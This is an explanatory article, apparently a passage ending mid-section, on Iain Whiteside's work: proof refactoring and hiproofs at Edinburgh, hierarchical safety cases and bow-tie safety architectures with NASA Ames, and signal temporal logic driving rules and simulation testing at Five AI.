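# Iain Whiteside: from formal proof at Edinburgh to safety assurance at NASA Ames and Five AI

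## The career in outline, and the Edinburgh doctorate on restructuring proofs

Iain Whiteside is a computer scientist who works on safety assurance, which means showing that a machine is safe enough before people depend on it. He started in a related field, machine-checked mathematical proof, with a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh on how to reorganise long proofs without breaking them. He then moved to research on aircraft safety, and later to self-driving cars.

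He listed Edinburgh's School of Informatics as his affiliation on his 2011 and 2012 papers, and Microsoft Research supported him there through its PhD scholarship programme. He completed his thesis, "Refactoring Proofs", in 2013, according to *Proof Engineering*, a web page by his Edinburgh co-author David Aspinall. He then held a post at Newcastle University, worked for SGT, a contractor at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and joined the British self-driving company Five AI. He was there in February 2022, when he gave a long two-part interview about his work. Bosch bought the company that year. The exact start dates of his three later posts are uncertain.

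Most of that later work concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. ("Assurance case" is the general term for such arguments about safety or any other property.) A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that a survey drone can fly over a certain stretch of farmland without endangering anyone below. Engineers break this into narrower claims, such as that the drone stays inside its area and lands safely if the radio link fails, until each claim rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test record or a calculation. Flying the same drone over a city needs a new argument. A safety case is laid out much like a mathematical proof, with a conclusion at the top and a tree of supporting claims beneath it, but a person has to judge whether its steps hold, while a program can check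 the steps of a formal proof.

### Proof scripts and why long ones are hard to keep

An interactive theorem prover is a program in which a person builds a proof step by step while the machine checks each one. Isabelle and Coq (now called Rocq) are two of the best known. The user enters the statement to prove, called the goal, and then a command called a tactic, which either settles the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. These commands make up the proof script, which the prover can rerun to reconstruct and check the whole proof.

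By around 2010 some of these scripts had become very large. In one, a team led by Gerwin Klein proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. *Towards Formal Proof Script Refactoring* (2011), by Whiteside, Aspinall, Lucas Dixon and Gudmund Grov, puts the scripts of seL4 and similar projects at roughly 10,000 to 200,000 lines. Each contained hundreds or thousands of lemmas (intermediate results that later proofs use) and took several person-years. People wrote them with little more than a text editor. Georges Gonthier, who led the machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem, spent months tidying his script by hand.

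Refactoring means changing the structure of a program or proof without changing what it does or proves. Programming environments have long helped with this, and can rename a function or move it to another file with one command. In his thesis, Whiteside set out to offer the same kind of help with proofs.

Whiteside and colleagues gave two reasons for proving such operations correct, even though the prover rechecks the script anyway. Rechecking a large development can take very long, so an operation that breaks it can waste a lot of time. A careless operation might also alter the statement of a lemma. If the altered lemma still has a valid proof, the prover accepts it, and the development no longer means what its author intended. They also pointed out that refactoring tools for ordinary programming languages were still full of bugs after almost twenty years of study.

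### What counts as a correct refactoring

Real proof languages are large, and most have no precise mathematical definition, which makes them hard to reason about. The 2011 paper therefore introduces a small language. A script in it is a sequence of lemmas and tactic definitions. Each lemma has a name, a statement and a proof, and the proofs use a readable block style close to Isabelle's. In a proof, "show" proves a current goal, "have" establishes a fact for later use, and "gap" marks a hole to fill in later. Evaluating a script from top to bottom builds two tables, one of tactics and one of lemmas, and the script is well-formed if the evaluation succeeds.

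A refactoring consists of an operation on scripts and a precondition for using it. Write L for the lemma table before the change and L′ for the table afterwards. The operation is correct if, for every well-formed script that meets the precondition:

1. the new script is well-formed too;
2. whenever L(l) = (γ, s), meaning that lemma l has statement γ and proof s, there is some lemma l′ in the new table with L′(l′) = (γ, s′).

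Names and proofs may change, then, and new lemmas may appear, but no statement may go missing.

Taken literally, the definition does not quite match what its authors wanted. It excludes deleting an unused lemma, which is on their own list of refactorings, because the deletion removes a statement and so fails the second condition. It also allows an operation that replaces the finished proof of an unused lemma with "gap", because a script with gaps still counts as well-formed. (The paper leaves detecting gaps to a separate proof check.) Both faults look easy to fix, and neither affects the refactorings that the paper works through in detail.

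Renaming a lemma is the simplest of those. Here is a short script in the paper's notation, slightly simplified. The first lemma swaps the two halves of an "and" statement, and the second uses the first.

```
lemma lemma1 : A ∧ B → B ∧ A
proof(impI ; conjI)
  show one : {A ∧ B} ⊢ B   by (conjE ; ax)
  show two : {A ∧ B} ⊢ A   by (conjE ; ax)
qed

lemma lemma2 : (A ∧ B → B ∧ A) ∧ (A → A)
proof(conjI)
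  show left  : A ∧ B → B ∧ A   by (lem lemma1)
  show right : A → A           by (impI ; ax)
qed
```

The names impI, conjI, conjE and ax are basic rules of logic. The first line of the first proof moves A ∧ B into the assumptions and splits the goal B ∧ A in two. Each "show" line then takes the assumption apart and finds its goal among the pieces. After renaming lemma1 to and_swap, the script reads:

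```
lemma and_swap : A ∧ B → B ∧ A
proof(impI ; conjI)
  show one : {A ∧ B} ⊢ B   by (conjE ; ax)
  show two : {A ∧ B} ⊢ A   by (conjE ; ax)
qed

lemma lemma2 : (A ∧ B → B ∧ A) ∧ (A → A)
proof(conjI)
  show left  : A ∧ B → B ∧ A   by (lem and_swap)
  show right : A → A           by (impI ; ax)
qed
```

The renaming requires that the original script be well-formed and that nothing in it already have the name and_swap. It is defined by a set of rules, one for each form that a script, a proof or a tactic can take. The rules change the name at the lemma's definition and the reference at each "lem lemma1", and everywhere else they are applied to the parts in turn. Anything above the lemma stays as it is, because a script can use a lemma only below its definition. A plain text search-and-replace would also turn a lemma10 further down into and_swap0.

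The correctness proof is by induction on these rules. For each rule, Whiteside and colleagues assume that the original script evaluates and show that the changed script evaluates to an equivalent pair of tables. They need the fresh name here because evaluation fails on a lemma whose name is already taken.

Other refactorings need subtler conditions. Two neighbouring lemmas can be swapped only if the lower one's proof still works when the upper one is missing from the table. In the small language, one could test this by looking for the upper lemma's name in that proof. In Isabelle, a tactic such as "auto" searches known facts automatically, so a proof can depend on a lemma that appears nowhere in its text. The paper therefore states the condition in terms of what the proof does when evaluated, which is safer but takes more work to check.

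Small operations can combine into larger ones. To extract part of a proof into a lemma, one first turns a "show" step into a named "have" step, then lifts it to the top level of the script. Combining two operations is safe only if the first always leaves a script that meets the second's precondition. The paper gives the lifting step no precondition, which works as long as the lifted fact does not rely on an earlier local one.

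### Hiproofs as the meaning of a script

All of this needs an exact account of what a script means. Whiteside took it from hiproofs, which Ewen Denney and two co-authors introduced in 2006. A hiproof is a proof tree whose parts can sit inside labelled boxes. The reader can open a box to see the steps inside or close it to see a single named step. Removing every box leaves an ordinary proof tree. Whiteside later worked with Denney at NASA Ames on hicases, which are safety cases whose parts can be collapsed in a similar way.

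The notation has few symbols. A semicolon puts one stage after another, ⊗ sets proofs side by side, "id" passes a goal through untouched, and [l] draws a box with the label l. Take this example, adapted from the 2011 paper:

[l](a ; (b ⊗ id)) ; [m](c)

Inside box l, step a splits the starting goal into two goals, and step b solves the first. The second leaves the box unsolved, and step c solves it inside box m. A reader who closes both boxes sees only that l reduces the starting goal to one other goal, which m solves.

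*Capturing Hiproofs in HOL Light* (Obua, Adams and Aspinall, 2013) states how the numbers of goals must match for the parts to fit. Each stage must take in exactly as many goals as the previous stage leaves, and a box must take in exactly one. In the example, *a* leaves two goals, *b* ⊗ id takes two and leaves one, and *c* takes one and leaves none.

In the small language, evaluating a proof on its goal produces a hiproof. Each lemma's proof goes into a box labelled with the lemma's name, so the finished tree shows where the script used each lemma. Whiteside and colleagues proved that the resulting hiproof is always a valid proof of the goal, with no subgoals left unproved if the script has no gaps. They also proved the converse, that every complete hiproof has a script that yields it, which follows easily because the language accepts a whole hiproof as a single tactic. The boxes are also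 the reason for the second condition for refactorings. Renaming a lemma changes the label on its box and therefore the hiproof, so a definition that required identical proofs would exclude even renaming.

### The 2012 paper, Polar, and how far the results reach

The small language of 2011 resembles Isabelle's. *An Essence of SSReflect* (2012), by Whiteside, Aspinall and Grov, deals with SSReflect, a proof language for Coq that Gonthier developed during his work on the four colour theorem. The paper picks out a subset, named eSSence, and translates each command into a tactic that builds hiproofs. Each sentence and each indented paragraph of the script becomes a labelled box, so the layout that SSReflect users already favoured now has a mathematical meaning.

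As an example, the paper refactors a six-sentence proof of (A → B → C) → (A → B) → A → C into three sentences and gives the assumptions descriptive names. One of the steps merges two consecutive sentences. The simple version of this step requires the first sentence to leave exactly one goal; if it leaves more, a different rule must attach the second sentence to the right branch. To keep the reasoning manageable, the authors strip a script of its indentation, refactor the flat list of sentences, and then restore the layout from the number of goals each sentence leaves. They prove that restoring the layout does not change which goals remain.

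*An Essence of SSReflect* almost certainly won the best-paper award at the 2012 conference on Mathematical Knowledge Management. Aspinall's page records that a paper from the thesis won but omits the title, and this was Whiteside's only paper in that conference's proceedings.

The last of the thesis-era papers is *Polar* (2013), which Dietrich, Whiteside and Aspinall presented in South Africa that December. Both earlier papers define their refactorings for one particular language, so they would have to be redefined for each new one. Polar represents a script as a graph and describes refactorings as rules for rewriting graphs. It came with ten refactorings and let users add more, according to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software. Polar's authors applied it to Hiscript, from Whiteside's thesis, and ΩScript, from Dominik Dietrich's work, both based on Isabelle's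 language. That is some evidence that the method is general, but both were research languages that Polar's authors had designed themselves.

Throughout the doctorate, the correctness results hold for simplified languages and do not carry over to full Isabelle or Coq. The 2011 language has no definitions, axioms or modules, which real developments use throughout. The 2012 paper replaces Coq's logic with a weaker one and leaves the soundness of its basic proof steps as a conjecture. Aspinall describes the Edinburgh work on hiproofs as theory-first, with only experimental prototypes.

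Tactician, an Edinburgh program described by Obua and colleagues, illustrates the difficulties of working with real proof scripts. It converts proofs for another prover, HOL Light, between a compact form and a step-by-step one. On files of several hundred lines, it typically encountered one or two constructs that it could not handle and that the user had to edit by hand. It could not process very large developments fully automatically. Whiteside's choice of a small language with an exact meaning allowed him to prove theorems but lost him users. He made a similar choice years later, when he designed a language for driving rules at Five AI.

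Work on proof maintenance in 2025 and 2026 includes both new theory and AI agents. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) transfer a safety proof for an aircraft collision-avoidance system to a restructured model, which cuts the manual proof steps from about 200 to about 20. A less formal approach, Skills-4-SE's *proof-refactoring-assistant*, gives an AI coding agent instructions for restructuring Isabelle or Coq proofs. The instructions require the agent to leave the meaning unchanged but can't guarantee that it will, so someone still has to compare the lemma statements before and after.

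## Safety cases with NASA Ames: hierarchical arguments and safety architectures

Whiteside began working on safety cases before he finished his thesis. During an internship at NASA's Ames Research Center, he worked with Ewen Denney, one of the inventors of hiproofs. NASA published the result, Denney and Whiteside's *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, in December 2012, and it gives his affiliation as Edinburgh. Denney, Whiteside and Ganesh Pai, Denney's colleague at Ames, then wrote a much shorter conference paper with the same title (2013).

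By 2015 Whiteside was at Newcastle University's School of Computing Science. He, Denney and Pai set out the mathematics behind the idea in *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases* (2015). In September 2017 the three presented *Model-Driven Development of Safety Architectures* (2017) at a conference in Austin, Texas. By then Whiteside had joined SGT, the contractor that employed Denney and Pai at Ames.

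### Goal Structuring Notation and the problem of size

The group drew its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation for safety cases. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim about safety. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the method for breaking a goal into narrower goals. A circle holds evidence, such as a reference to a test report. Context, assumption and justification nodes attach to goals and strategies and explain how to read them. A small diamond marks anything unfinished.

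Clothier, Denney and Pai, in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, give a small example about a drone's battery. Simplified and written out as text, it looks like this:

```
G1  The battery system tolerates failures acceptably
│     (context C1: an analysis of the ways the battery can fail)
├── S1  Argue over each known way of failing
│    ├── G2  The design eliminates short circuits
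│    │    └── E1  Results of the short-circuit analysis
│    └── G3  The design mitigates thermal runaway   ◇
└── S2  Argue from redundancy   ◇
      (assumption A1: the redundant systems fail independently)
```

Only the claim about short circuits has evidence so far. The claim about thermal runaway (uncontrolled overheating) still needs some, and nobody has yet worked out the argument from redundancy.

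Real arguments are far larger. Denney and colleagues mention a preliminary safety case for tracking aircraft on airport surfaces that ran to about 200 pages, with more to come in later versions. Denney and Whiteside give a range of 490 to 660 pages for a medium-sized North Sea oil platform. Whoever writes such a document usually has a clear plan, such as going through the aircraft's subsystems and then the phases of flight, but other readers soon lose track of it in the detail.

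### Hicases

The remedy was the hicase, an idea taken from hiproofs. A hicase is a safety case with the same kind of labelled boxes, which a reader can open or close into a single node. A strategy in a safety case resembles a tactic in a proof, and evidence resembles an axiom. Denney and Whiteside point out that the match is imperfect, because a proof needs only one valid route to a goal, while a safety case may support one goal by several independent strategies for extra assurance.

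GSN itself places few restrictions on how nodes connect, so the 2015 paper first defines a stricter version. A safety case is a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is the set of nodes, and the function l gives each node its type: goal, strategy, evidence, assumption, justification or context. The relation v → w means that an arrow runs from v to w. The arrows must form one or more finite trees, and they must obey four rules:

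1. Every tree starts with a goal.
2. Arrows leave only goals and strategies.
3. An arrow from a goal never leads to another goal.
4. An arrow from a strategy never leads to another strategy or to evidence.

The battery argument follows all four rules. Attaching E1 directly to S1 would break the fourth, because the diagram would then show evidence without the claim it supports.

The paper also formally defines a safety case as "fully developed" when every goal leads to some evidence. Denney and colleagues wrongly say that this is equivalent to requiring every path to end in evidence. If someone supplies evidence for G3 in the battery example, every goal leads to evidence, including G1, which does so through S1, but the path through S2 still ends in an empty strategy. Adopting the requirement on paths, which matches the authors' intention, would fix the problem.

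To add boxes, the paper introduces a second relation, ≤, where v < w means that v is inside w. A hicase is then ⟨N, l, →, ≤⟩. Four conditions, which the paper takes over from hiproofs, keep the two relations compatible. An arrow from outside a box must stop at its edge. An arrow out of a box must start at an ordinary node inside it. No chain of arrows may link a box to its own contents, and each box must have a single starting node. A fifth condition, new to hicases, sets the type of each box:

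- A hierarchical strategy starts with a strategy. It either leaves some goals for the argument below it to settle, or contains something unfinished.
- Hierarchical evidence usually starts with a strategy too, but everything inside it is finished and it leaves no goals over.
- A hierarchical goal starts with a goal, and anything directly below the box is a strategy or evidence.

The first theorem states that no box can meet the criteria for more than one of these types. An author therefore can't put a box around an unfinished argument and label it as evidence.

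The skeleton of a hicase h, written sk(h), is the flat safety case left after removing every box and redirecting each arrow that ended at a box to the first node inside. The main theorem is that adding a permitted box to a hicase h₁ produces a well-formed hicase h₂ with sk(h₁) = sk(h₂), so the flat argument is unchanged. This is a stronger guarantee than Whiteside had required of a proof refactoring, which could replace a lemma's proof as long as the lemma's statement stayed the same. Two further results show that the skeleton is one possible view of a hicase, and that a hicase viewed with any mixture of open and closed boxes is still a well-formed safety case.

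Read literally, the 2012 definition of removing a box connects the goal above the box to every node inside it. A goal would then point to other goals, which breaks the third rule. The 2015 definition connects the goal only to the box's first node. For lack of space, the 2015 paper omits the proofs that box types are exclusive and that skeletons are well-formed, and it only sketches the proof of the main theorem.

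### The detect-and-avoid example

The paper's running example comes from a real safety case for flying drones through airspace that other aircraft use. Its top goal, G7, is that a ground-based system can acceptably keep a drone clear of intruding aircraft. The argument below G7 covers both procedures and technical matters, including airworthiness and equipment. These are some of the boxes that the authors add:

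| Box | What it encloses | Why it has that type |
|---|---|---|
| HS1 | The chain of strategies from S2 to S4, with the goals between them | It starts with a strategy and leaves goals for the argument below |
| HE2 | Strategy S6 and everything below it, which together support goal G15 | It starts with a strategy, and nothing inside is unfinished |
| HS3 | The argument that supports goal G18, including strategy S10 | S10 is unfinished, so the box can't count as evidence |
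| HG2 | The whole branch from goal G8 downwards, including the three boxes above | It starts with a goal |

With HE2 closed, a reader sees goal G15 supported by one piece of evidence. Closing HG2 reduces the whole branch to a single claim. When all the boxes are closed, the diagram shrinks from 45 nodes to 6.

Denney and colleagues drew these diagrams in AdvoCATE, the Ames group's software for building safety cases. In the 2012 prototype, a user created a box by selecting the goals at its boundary. The program then checked that one of these goals led to all the others and that the new box would not partly overlap an old one. They developed the 2015 theory partly to give the program a specification, because they believed that tools for safety-critical work need assurance comparable to that of the systems they serve. However, the theorems apply to the specification, and AdvoCATE departs from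 it in at least one respect by letting several claims share a piece of evidence, which the strict tree structure forbids.

A larger limitation is that none of the theorems depends on the meaning of the text in the nodes. If the text of G7 were replaced with "the drone is invisible to radar", the hicase would still be well-formed. Denney and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers must still read the whole case, and they present the formal work as a source of confidence only in the case's structure.

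The evidence that boxes help reviewers is thin. In 2012 Denney and Whiteside claimed that hicases clarify a safety case and improve the quality of its argument. By 2015 the claim was that a hicase may "intuitively" be easier to understand. The drop from 45 nodes to 6 measures only the size of a diagram, and a smaller diagram could also make an error easier to miss. One of the 2012 examples, from the safety case for a NASA drone called Swift, uses a box to hide two supposedly unimportant goals about the autopilot, one of which is that its waypoints, the positions it steers by, are properly defined. A reviewer who reads only the closed view has to trust the author's judgement that this is minor. One could test whether boxes help by planting errors in a safety case and comparing how many of them reviewers find with and without boxes.

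### Bow ties and safety architectures

By 2017 the group had a more pressing practical need for a safety case. NASA was developing a traffic-management system for small drones and wanted to test it by flying several at once, some beyond their pilots' sight. The test area was a sparsely populated part of California's Central Valley, where crop-spraying planes and other light aircraft also fly low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, would allow the flights only on the basis of a safety case.

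That safety case relied heavily on bow-tie diagrams, which show how an accident could develop and what stands in its way. Each one concerns a hazard, meaning a normal activity that could become dangerous, such as flying drones out of sight. In the middle is the "top event", the moment when control is lost. Threats that could cause it are on the left, and the harm that could follow is on the right. Between them stand barriers. Those to the left of the top event should prevent it, and those to the right should stop it from turning into an accident. A barrier consists of one or more controls, which are specific devices or actions. Here is one path through a bow tie from the NASA case, slightly simplified:

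```
Threat:       another aircraft enters the test area
Prevention:   avoidance manoeuvres; independent flight abort
Top event:    a drone and the aircraft lose safe separation
Recovery:     actions by the drone's pilot
Consequence:  midair collision
```

An operation like this needs many bow ties, and engineers usually draw each one separately. Denney and colleagues found that the diagrams overlapped. An aircraft entering the test area was a threat in one diagram, as above, and the top event in another, with its own threats and barriers. The barriers between the intrusion and the loss of separation had to be the same in both, so anyone who changed one diagram had to remember to change the other.

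They solved this by storing a single model, called a safety architecture, and generating the bow ties from it. The model holds one shared list of events, barriers and controls and, for each hazard, a graph showing which events can lead to which others and what stands between them. To draw a bow tie, AdvoCATE takes one event in the graph as the top event and shows everything up to the nearest events on either side. Whether an event counts as a threat or a consequence therefore depends only on which event is chosen as the top event. The same model can produce a table of each crew member's duties, or a diagram of everything that relies on the radar.

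In this paper, Whiteside returns to his earlier subject, refactoring. The authors compare large changes to a safety architecture with refactoring a program, because both are tedious and easy to get wrong by hand. AdvoCATE can merge two barriers or split one event into two. In one example, the user splits "loss of safe separation" into an early stage, when the aircraft are closer than they should be, and a later near miss. AdvoCATE then warns that there is no barrier between them, which shows the engineers that they haven't modelled any automatic collision avoidance. It also warns when the same control appears twice on one path, since a device that has already failed can't be relied on again.

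The formal requirements on such changes are looser than those for hicases. If one event leads to another before the change, their counterparts must still be linked afterwards, and each control must stay with its barrier. The calculated risk may change, which is reasonable for changes that add detail, but engineers are left to check whether the new numbers make sense.

### Calculating the risk

Each barrier has an "integrity", which is the probability that it does not fail dangerously. If the barriers fail independently of one another and of the threat, the probability of an accident along one path is

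P(accident) = P(threat) × (1 − i₁) × (1 − i₂) × … × (1 − iₙ)

where i₁ to iₙ are the integrities. When two paths lead to the same event, AdvoCATE adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability that both occur, so as not to count that case twice.

Denney, Pai and Johnson, in *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS*, which Whiteside did not co-write, give figures for a simplified midair-collision path from the same safety case:

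| Barrier | Integrity | Chance of dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based surveillance | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Avoidance manoeuvres | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Emergency procedures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent flight abort | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Piloting actions | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.000000005, or 5 in a billion. If one flight in ten encountered an intruding aircraft (a figure chosen here for illustration), the chance of a collision would be 5 in 10 billion per flight. The authors also consider how severe a collision would be, and judge that the barriers reduce the risk from high to medium.

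The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If avoidance manoeuvres always fail when surveillance fails, because nobody knows that an aircraft is coming, the two together contribute a factor of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and a collision becomes 100 times as likely. The integrities are also only order-of-magnitude estimates, drawn from failure records, simulations and manufacturers' specifications or, where none of these exist, from cautious assumptions.

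Aircraft could enter the test area from general low-level traffic or from the circuit around a nearby airfield, and the NASA case treats these as separate hazards. An assessment based on one bow tie would count only part of the danger. A model that covers all the bow ties removes this source of error.

Clothier and colleagues recognise that independence needs its own justification, and they use GSN to provide it. Their argument that surveillance and avoidance fail independently has four parts, including the use of different data sources and a search for causes that could disable both. They also recommend structured arguments for critical barriers and for matters that are hard to quantify. In the NASA case, the FAA wanted more assurance that certain barriers were fit for purpose, and the team provided GSN arguments. Slides by Denney and Pai (2017), *Technology and Tool Development to Support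 Safety and Mission Assurance*, outline the argument for ground-based surveillance. It has to cover, among other things, how the system tracks an aircraft in the radar's "cone of silence", the blind region above the antenna, and whether the operators' display gives them an adequate picture.

The FAA approved the flights. To the authors' knowledge, when the paper was published in 2017, this was the first US approval to fly several drones out of sight over populated land in airspace open to other aircraft. They credit the views generated from the safety architecture, and the risk analysis based on it, with helping to persuade the regulator. This is better evidence of practical value than any available for hicases, although the approval shows only that the FAA found the case convincing and doesn't confirm a collision probability of a few in a billion. The group's methods have also lasted. *Assurance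 Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024), a set of conference slides, still presents GSN arguments and bow ties side by side.

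## Five AI: writing driving rules that a machine can check

Five AI, later called Five, was founded in 2015 to build a self-driving car. Its largest site was in Cambridge, according to its investor Amadeus Capital. Two of its researchers, Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, also held posts at Edinburgh's School of Informatics, Whiteside's old department.

In 2017 Five AI planned to run its own fleet of shared driverless cars. Two years later its cars carried passengers around a fixed 19 km route in the London suburbs of Bromley and Croydon, with safety drivers at the wheel. Stan Boland, the chief executive, told Lewin (2020) in *Self-driving cars* that the trial had shown how many rare situations the software would have to handle. Five had just over 100 employees and had raised $77 million in total, while Google's self-driving company, Waymo, had just announced a single funding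 round of $2.25 billion. Boland dropped the fleet plan and decided to sell software to larger developers. He told PhocusWire that the company earned its first revenue from its cloud testing platform in 2020.

By February 2022 Whiteside was Five's principal scientist and director of assurance. He described the company's approach to testing in the first half of *Iain Whiteside*, an interview on Building Better Systems, a podcast from the American research company Galois.

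### How many miles would be enough?

Whiteside argued that driving a self-driving car on real roads, with a person ready to take over, can't show that it is as safe as a human driver, because that would take "tens of billions of miles". He based this on a British rate of about one crash every 10 million miles.

That rate alone doesn't lead to such a large number. If a car crashes on average r times per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a crash is e^(−rn). For a car that crashes once every 10 million miles, the chance of 30 million clean miles is e^(−3), or about 5%. So 30 million miles without a crash would give 95% confidence that the car crashes no more often than human drivers do. Even 99.9% confidence would take only about 69 million miles.

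A car only slightly better than a person would probably fail the test, since one crash ends the run. To have an even chance of passing, a car would have to crash, on average, only once every 43 million miles. Measuring the crash rate itself takes far more driving than completing a clean run. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated both kinds of estimate for road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The 275 million and 8.8 billion miles in the table come from their paper, and the other mileages follow from the same standard formulas.

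| Event and human rate | Miles without one, for 95% confidence of doing no worse | Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | Miles to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash: 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million | 960 million | 3.8 billion |
| Death (US): 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 35 billion |

"Tens of billions" is therefore about right for measuring the death rate to within 10%, but much too high for the crash rate Whiteside quoted. His crash rate is also doubtful. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019), which Five AI published, gives one police-reported accident per 2.4 million miles in 2016, one serious injury per 12.6 million and one insurance claim per 75,000. Whiteside's figure is closest to the serious-injury rate.

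The case for simulation still holds after these corrections. Koopman and colleagues point out that every software fix can introduce new faults, so a developer who relies on road mileage has to restart the count after each change. Even thirty million miles per version is far more than a company with eight test cars could drive.

Waymo has since collected safety results from a large fleet, which the British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is strong evidence about serious injuries, but the distance is only about a fifth of the 275 million death-free miles in the table. Waymo also collected this evidence after removing the drivers, so it couldn't have informed the decision to remove them.

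### What simulation needs

In a simulator, a developer can run huge numbers of tests and include dangerous situations in every mile. A self-driving car's software has two main parts to test. The perception system turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and their positions, and the planner uses that list to choose the car's path. Koopman and colleagues note that tests of the planner can run much faster than real time if a simple model of perception errors replaces the perception system. Simulating the sensors takes so much computation that it may run slower than real time.

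Hundreds of thousands of simulated journeys are useful only if a program can assess them. An ordinary software test has one right answer, but there are usually several safe ways to handle a traffic situation. In Whiteside's example, a car is travelling at 70 mph on a motorway when a slower vehicle cuts into its lane. The car couldn't have prevented this, and it can't always drive slowly in case someone cuts in. A good driver reacts within a reasonable time and brakes until the gap is safe again. Whiteside chose signal temporal logic to state such rules precisely enough for a computer to check them.

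### Signal temporal logic and its scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating how measured quantities, such as speed and distance, must behave over time. It extends older temporal logics, which can state that one event must follow another but not that it must do so within half a second. Each STL rule produces a robustness value, a number that shows by how much the car kept or broke the rule. The value is positive if the car kept the rule, negative if it broke the rule, and zero at the borderline.

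The calculation starts with simple comparisons. If the rule is "the gap is at least 2 m" and the gap is 5 m, the value is 5 − 2 = +3. Larger rules combine these numbers by taking minimums and maximums. Here A and B stand for any smaller rules, and the times are in seconds:

| Rule | Meaning | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | The value of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two values |
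| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two values |
| always[0,5] A | A holds throughout the next 5 seconds | The smallest value of A in that time |
| eventually[0,3] A | A holds at some moment in the next 3 seconds | The largest value of A in that time |
| A until[0,3] B | B comes true within 3 seconds, and A holds up to then | See below |

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it. "Until" uses both a minimum and a maximum. For each moment in the next 3 seconds, the program takes the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value up to then. The score is the largest of these results.

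With these operators, Whiteside's cut-in rule looks roughly like this:

```
a slower car cuts in  →
    eventually[0,0.5] ( braking  until[0,3]  the gap is safe )
```

The car has half a second to start braking, and then 3 seconds of braking in which to reach a safe gap.

As an invented example of scoring, suppose a car cuts in 12 m ahead of a self-driving car that is closing on it at 6 m/s. The self-driving car reacts after 0.5 s, by which time the gap has shrunk by 3 m to 9 m. It then brakes at 3 m/s² while the other car holds its speed. The gap shrinks by another 6² ÷ (2 × 3) = 6 m before their speeds match, so the smallest gap is 3 m. The score for the rule "always keep a gap of at least 2 m" is therefore 3 − 2 = +1.

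The table adds two variations and a comfort rule, "never brake harder than 3 m/s²", which uses a limit that Whiteside mentions:

| Reaction time | Braking | Smallest gap | Score for "keep 2 m" | Score for comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 3 m | +1 | 0 |
| 1 s | 3 m/s² | 0 m | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 4.5 m | +2.5 | −1 |

With the slower reaction, the cars touch. Harder braking leaves more room but breaks the comfort rule by 1 m/s².

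The two scores in the last row are in different units, metres and metres per second squared. Joining the rules with "and" would give an overall score of −1, and a reader who saw only that number might mistake a jolt to the passengers for a near miss.

### A language for rules, and rules that conflict

Few road-safety experts can read raw STL, so Five built a domain-specific language (a small language designed for a particular job) for writing driving rules. Users start with basic quantities, such as a vehicle's speed or its distance from a lane marking, and combine them into named definitions that other rules can use. Whiteside, who described himself as a "domain specific language nerd", compared this to theorem proving, where people build on proved results without going back to the axioms.

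The language comes with a library of ready-made definitions. One detects whether a vehicle has changed lane, and the user can choose whether the change begins, for example, when the car reaches a certain sideways speed or only when it touches the lane marking. The editor warns users when they combine incompatible elements. The checking program stores the results for each part of a rule, so when someone edits the rule, it recalculates only what has changed.

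Whiteside admitted that the language doesn't yet hide all of the logic. It has operators that refer to the past as well as the future. These can make a single rule easier to write, but mixing the two kinds is confusing, and Five AI had to write a lot of documentation.

Sensible rules also conflict, which is a harder problem. For example, a car can't overtake if it must never leave its lane, and it can't make an emergency stop if it must never brake hard. Five dealt with these conflicts by writing exceptions into the rules and sorting the rules into categories. A car may leave its lane during a proper lane change, or when a crash is imminent, there is no time to brake and the next lane is clear. The categories include safety, comfort and compliance with the Highway Code, the official guide to road rules in Great Britain. Some rules require progress, such as driving at a reasonable speed for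 the road, because a car would otherwise be safest staying parked.

In Five's standard analysis, breaking a comfort rule counts against the car if the car was far from breaking a safety rule. Judging this takes some care, as the last row of the cut-in table shows. The car ended with 2.5 m to spare, and gentler braking would also have satisfied the safety rule, so the harder braking looks unnecessary, though it might have been essential if the other car had been closer.

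Whiteside worried that as the number of exceptions grew, rules might contradict each other or leave some situations uncovered. Five hadn't met this problem yet, he said, but it had worked mostly on motorways, which have no oncoming cars or pedestrians and so test the rules much less than city streets would.

STL rules can also guide a car's planner. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner at Five that searches for the best path within a set of mathematical constraints, which can include STL rules. A developer who used the same rules for planning and testing would need another way to find mistakes in them, because a car that followed a bad rule would still pass the test.

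### Searching for failures

Five AI describes a traffic situation by its parameters. For a cut-in, these might be how far ahead the other car starts, how much slower it is going, how close it is when it moves across and how fast it moves sideways. Even four parameters allow far too many combinations to test them all.

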